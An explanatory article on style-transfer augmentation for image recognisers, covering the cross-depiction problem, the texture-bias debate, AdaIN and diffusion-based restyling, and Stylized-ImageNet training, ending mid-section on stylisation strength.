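# Style-transfer augmentation for recognising objects across photographs and artworks

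## Why recognisers trained on photographs fail on artworks

Style-transfer augmentation is a method of training image recognisers, the programs that name or locate the objects in a picture. It repaints training photographs in the styles of other images, usually paintings, and keeps the original labels, so a repainted photograph of a dog is still labelled "dog". The aim is a recogniser that also works on paintings, drawings and cartoons. Most recognisers are trained on photographs, and their accuracy drops, often by a lot, on other kinds of pictures.

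The cross-depiction problem is the task of recognising an object in any kind of depiction, such as a photograph, painting or drawing. *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (Cai, Corradi and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a train. People can recognise one in a colour photograph, in the fuzzy blobs of Turner's *Rain, Steam, and Speed* and in the silhouette on a British road sign, although the three pictures have almost no visual features in common.

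The same researchers tested software on their dataset of 50 object classes, each split about evenly between photographs and artworks. They trained a simple classifier on neural network features from 30 photographs per class, then tested it on unseen pictures. It got 97% of photographs right and 73% of artworks. When they trained it on artworks instead, it got 89% of artworks right. So artworks are somewhat harder in any case (perhaps 8 of the 24 lost points), but most of the loss comes from training on photographs.

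Cai and colleagues compared the average picture of each class and found that, in 67% of comparisons, photographs and artworks of one class lay further apart than two different classes in the same medium. They conclude that how an object is depicted changes a picture more than which object it is. The measure is crude because it uses little more than raw pixels, and a third of the comparisons went the other way. A more suggestive result comes from one of their older methods, which represents an object as a set of parts with learned distances between them. After training on photographs, it scored 85% on photographs and 83% on art. An object's layout therefore seems to change less than its surface when it is painted.

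### How a convolutional classifier builds its features

Most experiments on this problem use convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN applies filters, which are small grids of learned numbers, to an image. It slides each filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The output is a map, called a channel, with high values wherever the local pattern matches the filter, for example along vertical edges. Each layer has many filters and produces a stack of channels, and each filter in the next layer runs over the whole stack. Later channels can therefore respond to combinations of earlier patterns, such as stripes, fur, an eye or a wheel. ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN that is the standard test model in this field, averages each channel over all positions just before classification. A final layer then turns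 those averages into a score for each class.

Averaging each channel over all positions discards where a pattern occurred, so a channel that responds to fur gets a high average whether the image shows a cat or a fur rug. Information about shape can still get through, because the late channels respond to large regions of the image, but the design doesn't guarantee it. A channel's statistics are its average and standard deviation over all positions, and several methods in later sections manipulate these two numbers.

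In *Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs*, Westlake, Cai and Hall (2016) retrained networks that had been trained on photographs to find people in art, while freezing a varying number of the early layers. Freezing the first three or four layers made no real difference, but freezing five or more made accuracy fall quickly. This suggests that edges and simple patterns carry over from photographs to paintings, but the more specialised features built from them do not.

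### The texture-bias experiment

By 2018 there were reasons to doubt the traditional view that these specialised features respond to shape, with edges combining into parts and parts into objects. One reason came from BagNets, networks designed to use only small patches of an image, with no information about how the patches fit together. With patches of nine by nine pixels, a BagNet still had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 did so for 93%.

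In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether CNNs recognise objects by shape or texture. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. These textures were patterns with the same statistics all over, such as elephant skin or a crowd of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four of their CNNs classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one image with the colours and textures of another, to combine the objects and textures into 1,280 cue-conflict images, most of which had the shape of one class and the texture of another. The best-known example is a cat with elephant skin, for which ResNet-50's top prediction was "Indian elephant".

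People and networks classified the same images. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, then clicked on one of 16 icons. The study included nine experiments, with 97 observers and 48,560 trials in total. In the central cue-conflict test, ten observers judged 1,280 images each. Shape bias was the share of answers that matched the shape class, among those that matched either the shape or the texture class.

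| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Human observers | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People still showed a substantial shape bias when the experimenters told a separate group to ignore shape and click on the texture. The networks' results depended more on the images. Their texture bias was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues created the conflict between shape and texture by filling the silhouette of one object with the texture of another, instead of using style transfer. They also noted that a substantial fraction of the style-transfer images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. The shape-bias score does not reflect this difficulty because it excludes every answer that matches neither class.

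CNNs trained on photographs rely on texture. An artist replaces the texture of a dog with brushstrokes or ink, but usually keeps enough of its shape for people to recognise it. If texture misleads the network on artworks, it should help to repaint each training photograph in a random style while keeping its label, so that only shape still predicts the label. Geirhos and colleagues built a version of ImageNet on this principle, Stylized-ImageNet. Even if the texture finding is entirely right, this remedy is incomplete, because artists also exaggerate proportions, use odd perspectives and invent poses, and repainting a photograph cannot reproduce those changes.

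### Challenges to the finding

The texture-bias result shaped several years of research before anyone directly challenged it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make three criticisms of the cue-conflict images and how people responded to them. The transferred "texture" also includes colour and bits of contour. Style transfer spreads it over the background as well as the object, which gives a network that averages over positions far more texture evidence than shape evidence. The human observers answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

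They instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They damaged global shape by cutting each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a six-by-six grid. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. The figures below give the share of its original accuracy that each observer or network retained.

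| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

On this evidence, the older ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape (small parts and contours), and a better training recipe removes much of that dependence. The network in the last row has a different design, a transformer, and was trained on images paired with text. Its profile is close to the human one. Burgert and colleagues suggest that what looked like texture bias in 2018 may have been reliance on local shape.

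The columns are hard to compare, though. By the researchers' own image measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape signal. A network could lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling removes more shape than smoothing removes texture.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of blurring, which removes texture, and a smooth warping of the image, which distorts shape. The comparison uses settings at which both transformations do similar damage to the separability of the classes. To measure this damage, the paper computes J for a set of images, which is the scatter between the classes divided by the scatter within them, in a fixed space of hand-designed image features. The damage is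 then 1 − J(altered)/J(clean), which is zero if the classes remain as easy to separate as before. All five CNNs tested lost more accuracy from the blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

This doesn't settle the matter either, because Jiang and colleagues changed the transformations as well as matching their strength, so it is hard to tell which change reversed the result. Blurring also softens contours, and in their own checks it removed a fair amount of the image's edge structure. Warping bends local parts without cutting them up, so it may be a gentle test of the cue that Burgert's group found to be important. Jiang's group limits its conclusion to the transformations, models and dataset it used.

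Another criticism concerns the shape-bias score. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose among all their classes, their top answer matched the shape of a cue-conflict image 4% of the time and the texture 21%, so about three answers in four matched neither. When they could choose only among the benchmark's categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Taken at face value, these averages imply a shape bias of 16% with all classes and 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and images.

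Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from cleaner pictures of shapes and textures, which people identify far more consistently than the original images. ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49 on this test, which is almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the originals. But they took the shapes from classes with distinctive shapes (clocks, hourglasses) and the textures from classes with distinctive textures (strawberries, brain coral). The new test therefore measures how well a network can use each cue when that cue is clear, not which cue determines its answer when the two disagree.

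*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still mostly follow texture on a new set of cue-conflict images, and that adding language guidance during training shifts them towards shape. The best-supported claim is that CNNs trained in the ordinary way on photographs often follow texture when it contradicts shape. How much they need texture to recognise an ordinary photograph is still disputed, and that question is more relevant to art. A painted dog is closer to a dog with its usual texture missing than to a cue-conflict image, because brushstrokes are not the texture of another class. Style-transfer augmentation could still work if the critics are right, since repainting a photograph disturbs its fine contours as well as its textures, but it would then work for a different reason.

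### The test sets

Four collections of pictures supply most of the evidence on whether any of this helps with art.

PACS is a benchmark for domain generalisation, which means training on some kinds of image and testing on a kind never seen in training. It is named after its four domains, or kinds of image: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, assembled its 9,991 images in seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person). Under its leave-one-domain-out protocol, researchers train on three domains, holding back a tenth of those images to choose settings, then test on the whole of the fourth, and repeat this for each domain. With AlexNet, an early CNN, plain training on the other three domains gave 63% on paintings, 63% on cartoons, 54% on sketches and 88% on photographs. A network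 tested on cartoons has already trained on paintings and sketches as well as photographs, so a standard PACS score does not show how a recogniser trained only on photographs would perform.

Office-Home is larger, with about 15,500 images of everyday objects in 65 categories. Its four domains are Art (such as paintings and sketches), Clipart, Product (objects on plain backgrounds) and Real-World (ordinary photographs). *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for a slightly easier task, in which the learner may use unlabelled images from the test domain. Domain generalisation studies use the same images with the leave-one-domain-out protocol. Some Art categories are small, with as few as 15 pictures.

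ImageNet-R comes closer to testing a recogniser trained only on photographs. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. ImageNet's own annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings, so ImageNet should contain few of either. ResNet-50 correctly classifies 92.1% of ordinary photographs in these 200 classes, but only 36.1% of the renditions. It keeps about 39% of its accuracy, compared with 80% when Burgert's group smoothed away texture. The two tests differ in too many ways for a strict comparison (the smoothing test used 16 broad categories and mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 already classified with confidence), but the size of the difference suggests that missing texture is not the only problem. ImageNet-R also includes toys, sculptures,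 origami and embroidery. A photograph of a plush elephant has real light and perspective, so a gain on ImageNet-R is not purely a gain on paintings and drawings.

People-Art tests detection, where the program has to find each object and draw a box around it. Westlake and colleagues labelled people in pictures from 41 art movements, plus cartoons and photographs. A detection counts as correct if the predicted and true boxes share more than half of the area they cover together. The score is average precision, which rises as a detector finds more of the people with fewer false alarms. Their best detector reached 43% after tuning on photographs and 59% after tuning on People-Art. When they removed its information about where features lay within each candidate box, the score fell from 59% to 40%, another sign that layout matters in art. The collection leaves out Chinese, Egyptian and African art,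 among much else.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Studies of style-transfer augmentation report accuracy on three kinds of picture, and a gain on one does not imply a gain on another.

- **Real artworks** are pictures made by a person, such as paintings, drawings and cartoons. Accuracy on these is what the cross-depiction problem is about.
- **Stylised photographs** are photographs that style transfer has repainted. They are cheap to make in any number, so they are a popular test, but they keep the camera's perspective and the original pose. A network that trained on such pictures also has the advantage of having met their quirks before.
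- **Clean photographs** are ordinary and unaltered. Accuracy on them, or clean accuracy, matters because texture is a useful clue in a photograph, and a network that has learned to ignore it may do worse there.

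## How style transfer repaints a photograph

Style transfer combines a content image, here a training photograph, with a style image, usually a painting. Every version of the method has to separate the arrangement of the objects from their texture, and how it does so determines whether the photograph's label is still correct for the repainted picture.

### Repainting by optimisation

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, used a CNN to measure how closely images match. Their network, VGG-19, had already learned to recognise objects, and they left it unchanged. An optimiser starts with a third image, made of random noise, and adjusts its pixels step by step until the image matches the photograph in one respect and the painting in another.

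The content loss measures how much the new picture differs from the photograph in one fairly late layer of VGG-19. It is the sum of the squared differences between their feature values at every position in every channel. A low content loss therefore requires the same patterns in the same places. Late layers don't fix the exact pixels, though, so the new picture can still have brushstrokes.

The style loss has to ignore position, because the aim is to copy the painting's surface and leave its objects behind. Gatys and colleagues used the Gram matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of channels in a layer:

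Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ·Fⱼₖ

Fᵢₖ is the value of channel i at position k. Suppose one channel responds to yellow and another to short curved strokes. Their entry in the Gram matrix is large if the painting has yellow curved strokes, and small if the yellow and the strokes occur in different places. Rearranging the positions the same way in every channel leaves every entry unchanged. The style loss compares the Gram matrices of the new picture and the painting in five layers, from early to late, so it covers both fine and coarse textures.

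The optimiser minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. Usually no picture fully minimises both, so the result depends on the weights. When the style loss has the dominant weight, the result is a textured version of the painting with hardly any of the photograph left.

This method is slow because every picture needs its own optimisation. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, timed it at about 14 seconds for a 256-pixel-square image, using 500 steps. At that rate, a million photographs would take one graphics card more than five months. Geirhos and colleagues used the slow method for their 1,280 cue-conflict images but switched to Huang and Belongie's faster method for Stylized-ImageNet, partly to save time. They also wanted the training and test images to come from different stylisation methods, so that their results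 wouldn't depend on a single one.

### AdaIN, step by step

Huang and Belongie's method, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), takes 0.027 seconds for an image of the same size, or about seven and a half hours for a million images. It replaces the optimisation with arithmetic on channel statistics and a network trained in advance to generate the result.

1. An encoder, made of the early layers of VGG-19, turns the photograph and the painting into stacks of channels. By this point the network has halved the height and width three times, so a 256-pixel image has become a grid of 32 by 32 positions, with 512 channels.
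2. For each channel of the photograph, AdaIN subtracts the channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation.
3. It then multiplies by the standard deviation of the same channel in the painting and adds the painting's mean.
4. A decoder, roughly the encoder in reverse, turns the altered channels back into a picture.

Steps 2 and 3 together are the AdaIN formula, where c is a channel of the content image, s is the same channel of the style image, μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation:

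AdaIN(c, s) = σ(s)·(c − μ(c))/σ(c) + μ(s)

For example, suppose a channel has only four positions, with the values 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. Step 2 gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the painting's channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, step 3 gives 8.66, 9.55, 10.45 and 11.34.

The formula changes all four values but keeps their order, because it multiplies by a positive number and adds a constant. If the 7 marked the edge of a dog's ear, the strongest response is still at the ear. Contours therefore stay roughly in place, which makes it reasonable to keep the label "dog".

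The gaps between values do change. In the example, the gap between neighbouring values shrinks from 2 to 0.89, so a faint contour can fade if the painting varies little in that channel.

AdaIN takes only two numbers per channel from the painting, so the positions of things in the painting are lost. Huang and Belongie also tried replacing AdaIN by giving the decoder the full features of both images, side by side. The contours of objects in the style image then appeared in the output, which is highly undesirable in a training picture labelled "dog".

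Only the decoder needs training. Huang and Belongie used roughly 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings, again with two losses. For the content loss, they passed the decoder's picture back through the encoder and measured how far its features were from the ones AdaIN had produced. For the style loss, they compared the picture's channel means and standard deviations with the painting's in four layers. The trained decoder also works on paintings it was not trained on, so one network can apply tens of thousands of styles.

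Huang and Belongie found indirect evidence that the mean and standard deviation of each channel can represent a style. Earlier work had found that networks for a single style train better with instance normalisation, which standardises each channel within each image, than with batch normalisation, which standardises each channel across a group of images. One explanation was that instance normalisation removes differences in contrast. But the advantage persisted when Huang and Belongie gave all the training images the same contrast. It mostly disappeared when they first repainted all the images in one style, which suggests that these statistics carry much of what people see as style. Unlike the Gram matrix, they don't show which patterns occur together, so they can't carry all of it.

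### Stylisation strength

AdaIN has a dial, the stylisation strength α. It blends the photograph's original features with the restyled ones before the decoder draws the picture:

output = decoder((1 − α)·c + α·AdaIN(c, s))

At α = 0.5, the four values in the example become 4.83, 6.28, 7.72 and 9.17, halfway between the old and the new. At α = 1, the picture is fully restyled. Geirhos and colleagues used α = 1 for Stylized-ImageNet, and Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021) used it in *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* to restyle the training images of PACS and Office-Home. Even α = 0 doesn't return the exact photograph, because the picture still passes through the encoder and decoder.

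### When the label survives

Nobody checks the labels of a million stylised photographs by hand, but semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image, offers an indirect test. The original labels remain correct only if stylisation leaves the contours in place. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) trained networks on street scenes from a computer game and tested them on real streets. With a ResNet-50, a recipe built mainly on AdaIN raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 25% to 40%. That gain would be hard to explain if AdaIN moved contours very far.

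Fine detail is less likely to survive. Each position in the encoder's grid represents an 8-by-8-pixel block, and the decoder has to redraw that block from features that no longer specify it exactly. An eye-ring that distinguishes two bird species may be lost. Small objects should also be harder to preserve, because an object 16 pixels across covers only two positions in each direction, which leaves little contour. The result also depends on the style image. Eisenhardt and colleagues note that simple styles can wash out textures, while busy ones can add artefacts.

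Geirhos and colleagues' results suggest that most ImageNet labels still fit the photographs after stylisation. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs had the right class among its top five guesses for 79% of unseen stylised photographs, compared with 93% when it trained and tested on ordinary ones. The 14-point gap includes pictures in which the object is still present but harder to recognise, as well as any in which it has vanished.

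Adding AdaIN-stylised copies to the training photographs can help a network recognise materials in blurred or noisy photographs. This is surprising because style transfer should do the most harm to classes defined by texture. Wood, for example, can lose its grain and perhaps its brown colour too. *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues, 2020) tested ten materials, including wood, glass, fabric and skin. The stylised copies raised accuracy from 59% to 65% on blurred photographs and from 44% to 47% on noisy ones. Some information about the material must survive stylisation, or at least labels that no longer fit their images do less harm than expected. But the network was also trained on every original photograph, so the experiment doesn't show that stylised photographs alone could teach it to recognise wood.

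*Stylizing ViT* (2026) presents a stylisation method designed to preserve anatomy in medical images, where a small change in a cell's appearance can change the diagnosis. On a set of tissue images, accuracy stayed about the same whether stylised images made up a third of each training batch or all of it. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset and a purpose-built method.

### Engines that alter more than statistics

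AdaIN is still in use in 2026, but it is a fairly blunt tool, and later methods change the picture in other ways.

In *ETNet*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2019) argue that one pass is too few when the photograph and the painting differ a lot. Their network works at three resolutions, from coarse to fine. At each, it calculates how far the current picture is from the photograph's features and from the painting's Gram matrices, then predicts a correction and adds it. Over the three rounds, the picture moved much closer to the painting's style, with the average style loss falling from 28.3 to 7.2, but it lost some of the photograph's content, with the content loss rising from 10.9 to 18.4. Song and colleagues designed ETNet to keep the spatial structure, and they criticise rival methods for distorting it.

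Svoboda, Anoosheh and colleagues (2019) designed the method in *Two-Stage Peer-Regularized Feature Recombination for Arbitrary Image Style Transfer* to let the geometry change. They point out that content and style aren't fully separable, because the shape of a painted object depends partly on how the artist paints. Their method, TPFR, stores content features and style features separately. For each position in the photograph, it finds the positions in the style image with the most similar content and averages their style features. A second stage reverses the roles and rebuilds the content features from positions with similar style, so shapes can change. One of the training losses limits these changes by pulling the content of the finished picture back towards the photograph's.

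Another approach is to learn an artist's style from many works. In *A Style-Aware Content Loss for Real-time HD Style Transfer*, Sanakoyeu, Kotovenko and colleagues (2018) train a separate encoder and decoder for each style on a group of related paintings. A second network learns to distinguish the output from real paintings, and the decoder learns to produce output that this network classifies as real. The method, which Lin and colleagues abbreviate to SACL, is unusual in that its content loss compares the photograph and the output using the encoder being trained. The encoder can therefore learn to drop details that the style leaves out.

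Style transfer can alter the edges of objects as well as the surfaces between them. In Sanakoyeu and colleagues' van Gogh example, the outline of a bell tower takes on the style too. The risk that an image no longer matches its label depends on the artist. The same study's encoder for Jackson Pollock, known for abstract paintings, keeps hardly any of the objects' structure, so a photograph labelled "dog" may no longer show a recognisable dog in his style.

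Lin and colleagues compared these style-transfer methods as sources of training data. ETNet changed photographs the most, with an average Gram-matrix distance of 2.33 from the originals, against 1.58 for AdaIN and 1.52 for TPFR. But AdaIN gave larger gains on corrupted photographs than ETNet, so the amount of restyling is a poor guide to its value for training.

SACL did best of all on noisy photographs, raising accuracy on them from 44% to 62% in the materials experiment. When Lin and colleagues filtered the finest detail out of the stylised images, accuracy fell to 46%, so nearly all of the gain had come from detail that people can barely see. On PACS the same filtering removed only about a third of the gain. A network can evidently learn from side effects of the stylising engine as well as from the visible style, so it is risky to credit an improvement to "style" without such a check.

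### Restyling with diffusion models

Diffusion models are image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures, usually with a text description as a guide. To restyle a photograph, a technique called SDEdit first adds noise to it:

noisy picture = √a·photograph + √(1 − a)·noise

The model then removes the noise while following a prompt such as "a painting of a dog". A strength setting s, between 0 and 1, controls how much noise is added. As s rises, a falls towards zero, and less of the photograph constrains the result. AdaIN keeps the layout at any α because its formula preserves the order of the values. SDEdit has no such guarantee, so at high strength the pose, proportions and even the object can change.

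Other variants give more control. InstructPix2Pix is a diffusion model trained to follow editing instructions, such as turning a picture into a watercolour. ControlNet adds another input, such as an edge map of the original photograph, to preserve the photograph's structure.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, compared several of these methods under matched conditions. Labels were hard to keep correct for closely related classes. Without extra training on the birds being depicted, the diffusion model often produced distorted birds or the wrong species at high strength, so for models without this training they reduced the strength s from 0.9 to 0.1, a setting that barely changes the photograph. On a collection of 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, all four methods they tested lowered accuracy, in the worst case from 42% to 33%.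 When they grouped the same images into 123 broader orders, the best method raised accuracy by half a percentage point.

The results were much better with everyday objects. Li and colleagues took 20 photographs for each of 345 classes in DomainNet, a large collection that also includes paintings, clip art and sketches. They generated five new images from each photograph and tested a ResNet-50 on every kind of picture. DiffuseMix, the closest of these methods to ordinary style transfer, changes the style with InstructPix2Pix and then joins part of the result to part of the original. Real Guidance and Diff-Mix both use SDEdit, but Diff-Mix replaces the object with one from another class, changes the label to match and keeps the background.

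| | Photographs | Paintings | Clip art | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 24.5% | 6.0% | 6.4% | 2.3% |
| DiffuseMix | 32.4% | 10.7% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| Real Guidance | 42.1% | 17.0% | 22.4% | 11.4% |
| Diff-Mix | 49.7% | 24.7% | 31.6% | 24.9% |

Accuracy on photographs doubled with Diff-Mix, so a good part of the improvement on paintings probably comes from having more training images. But having more images doesn't explain all of it. Without generated images, the network was a quarter as accurate on paintings as on photographs, and with Diff-Mix it was half as accurate.

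However, these aren't quite results for a recogniser trained only on photographs. Li and colleagues put the name of a domain into their prompts, and their generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, had probably been trained on a great deal of art. *Opt-In Art* (2024) estimates that 33% of the images in a collection used to train version 1.4 contain artwork, or more than 191 million images. AdaIN also uses paintings, but it takes only two numbers per channel from each, whereas a diffusion model may already have learned how artists draw a dog.

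## Training on stylised photographs

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) by running every ImageNet photograph through AdaIN at full strength (α = 1). For each photograph, they took the style from a painting picked at random from the 79,434 in Painter by Numbers, a Kaggle collection. They first cropped each painting to the largest possible square and shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so each painting was used for about 16 of them on average. They also stylised the validation photographs to make a matching test set.

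Each photograph got only one stylised copy, which stayed the same throughout training. A photograph of a dog might take its colours and brushwork from a Monet, and the network would train on that picture dozens of times. The painting's style is still a poor clue to the label, because nearly all of the 15 or so other photographs given that style show something other than a dog.

### The training schedules

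Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) in three ways. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and the learning rate sets how much the network's weights change at each training step.

- **SIN only.** The network trained on stylised photographs for 60 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after 20 epochs and again after 40.
- **SIN and ImageNet together.** The stylised and ordinary photographs formed one dataset of twice the size. Training lasted 45 epochs, with the same drops in learning rate after 15 and 30.
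- **Both, then fine-tuning on ImageNet.** The jointly trained network continued for another 60 epochs on ordinary photographs alone, at a learning rate of 0.01 and then 0.001. Geirhos and colleagues named the result Shape-ResNet.

Training includes ordinary photographs to protect clean accuracy. That accuracy fell sharply after training on SIN only, but in Shape-ResNet it ended slightly above its original level.

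All three training schedules started from a network already trained on ImageNet, because this worked better than starting from scratch. Even the "SIN only" network had therefore learned from ordinary photographs first. After training on SIN, it recognised 82.6% of ordinary photographs (counting its top five guesses). Geirhos and colleagues present this as evidence that features learned on SIN carry over to ordinary photographs, but some of the network's ability to recognise them may be left over from the earlier training.

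The schedules also differ in length. Counting repeats, SIN-only training used about 77 million images, joint training about 115 million, and the full Shape-ResNet schedule about 192 million. A difference between two of these networks could come from the extra training as well as the mix of images.

*Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods* (Brochu, 2019) repeated the procedure on four smaller datasets. The table shows how well ResNet-34, a smaller version of ResNet-50, recognised stylised test photographs after each kind of training. For dog breeds and food, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top five guesses.

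| | Trained on photographs | Trained on stylised photographs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice (6 types) | 50.7% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 87.4% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Dog breeds (120) | 34.5% | 74.4% | 75.7% |
| Food (101 dishes) | 18.2% | 71.1% | 73.3% |

Accuracy on stylised photographs was slightly higher after training on both ordinary and stylised photographs than after training on stylised photographs alone. This is a good argument for training on both together, although the mixed dataset was also twice as large.

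Brochu then added a second output to the network, trained to distinguish stylised photographs from ordinary ones. During training, a gradient reversal step flips the sign of this output's corrections before they reach the shared layers. The shared layers therefore learn features that make the two kinds of image hard to tell apart, which should favour shape. Brochu reports that this addition increased shape bias and robustness but did not improve accuracy.

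### What SIN training changed

Training ResNet-50 only on SIN raised its shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%, compared with 96% for people. Geirhos and colleagues found similar results for AlexNet and VGG-16. The SIN-trained ResNet-50 also chose shape more often than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the texture-filled silhouettes. Those images weren't made with style transfer, so familiarity with the quirks of stylised pictures can't easily explain the result.

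On SIN's test photographs, the SIN-trained network had a top-five accuracy of 79.0%, compared with 16.4% for a network trained only on ImageNet. This is more direct evidence of shape recognition than a higher shape bias, which can occur without the network recognising more shapes.

Brochu's results with dice suggest that the 16.4% reflects more than the ordinary network's reliance on texture. Part of the drop on stylised photographs probably comes from how strange they look to a network that has never trained on any. The six types of dice differ in their number of faces, so a network should need little texture information to tell them apart. Yet a network trained on photographs of dice was right 99.9% of the time on new photographs and only 50.7% of the time on stylised ones. Guessing would give about 17%.

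### The small-patch control

A network might do well on SIN without using shape if AdaIN left some of each object's original texture in place. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with BagNets, which use only small patches of an image. They trained BagNets on SIN with the same 60-epoch schedule as ResNet-50. The table gives top-five accuracy for networks tested on the kind of image they trained on.

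| Largest region a feature can cover | ImageNet | SIN |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted (ResNet-50) | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The network with 9-pixel patches reached three quarters of ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only about an eighth on SIN. Patches this small are far from enough to classify SIN, so the SIN-trained ResNet-50 must be combining information over larger areas.

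The control doesn't show that stylisation removed only texture. AdaIN's decoder has to redraw blocks about the size of a 9-pixel patch, so stylisation will have damaged contours that small as well as textures such as fur and scales.

A high score on SIN also does not require the outline of the whole object. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224-pixel image, yet a network limited to patches of that size scored 48.9%. Small parts, such as an eye or the rim of a wheel, evidently survive stylisation often enough to be useful. This fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that networks depend heavily on local shape.

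### Restyling at random during training

SIN fixes the style of each photograph before training. Chun and Park (2021), in *StyleAugment*, criticise this for lack of diversity, because each photograph appears in only one of roughly 80,000 available styles. The alternative is to stylise during training, so the same photograph can look different in each epoch.

The objection is reasonable, but the only direct test found that storing more copies helped only slightly. Eisenhardt and colleagues stored three stylised copies of each street scene instead of one, with styles from a pool of 10,000 paintings. The average overlap between predicted and true regions on real streets rose from 32.5% to 32.9%. One stylised copy per image already exposes the network to thousands of styles across different images, which may provide most of the benefit.

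Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020), in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, express random stylisation as a function S with two settings, a set of style images Q and a stylisation probability p. Each time a training image x comes up, S does one of two things:

- with probability 1 − p, it leaves x as it is
- with probability p, it picks a style image s at random from Q and replaces x with the AdaIN result T(x, s)

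Training then minimises the usual classification loss L, which is large when the network f gives the correct label y a low probability. For one image, the expected loss is

(1 − p)·L(f(x), y) + p·average over s in Q of L(f(T(x, s)), y)

Both terms use the same label y, so they can both be small only if the model uses features that predict the label with or without restyling. SIN-only training corresponds to p = 1 with one fixed style for each photograph. Joint training has the same proportions of original and stylised images as p = 0.5.

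Somavarapu and colleagues trained on PACS for 80 epochs, stylising each image at full strength with probability p = 0.1. On average, each training image therefore appeared in a new style eight times and in its own style 72 times.

They also tried three choices of Q. The first was Painter by Numbers. Because rival methods don't have those extra pictures, the second took styles only from the other training domains, so a photograph might take on the style of a cartoon or a sketch. The third restyled each image with others from its own domain, such as photographs with photographs. The second choice needs no outside data, but it needs training images from more than one domain. Those domains can all consist of photographs. On VLCS, a benchmark built from four photograph collections, the second choice and painting styles both averaged 73.8%.

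Restyling in every epoch is slow. At the 0.027 seconds per image that Huang and Belongie measured, stylising half of ImageNet afresh in each of 60 epochs would take about 12 days on one graphics card. *Style Augmentation* (Jackson, Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues, 2018) uses a faster method that doesn't need a painting. Its style-transfer network normally has two parts. One turns a painting into an embedding, a list of 100 numbers that describes its style. The other repaints the photograph. In most of its layers, this second part standardises each channel, then gives it a new mean and standard deviation calculated from the embedding. This is close to AdaIN, except that the network learns how to calculate the new statistics from the style.

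Jackson and colleagues dropped the first part when choosing a style. They calculated the mean and covariance of the embeddings of all the Painter by Numbers paintings, where the covariance describes how the 100 numbers in each embedding vary together. During training, they drew a random embedding from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance. The resulting style statistically resembles the collection but does not come from an actual painting. They judged whether the styles were plausible by looking at examples, so it is harder to say whether every such style is.

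Stylisation strength also works differently here. Jackson and colleagues blend two embeddings:

z = α·(random embedding) + (1 − α)·(embedding of the photograph itself)

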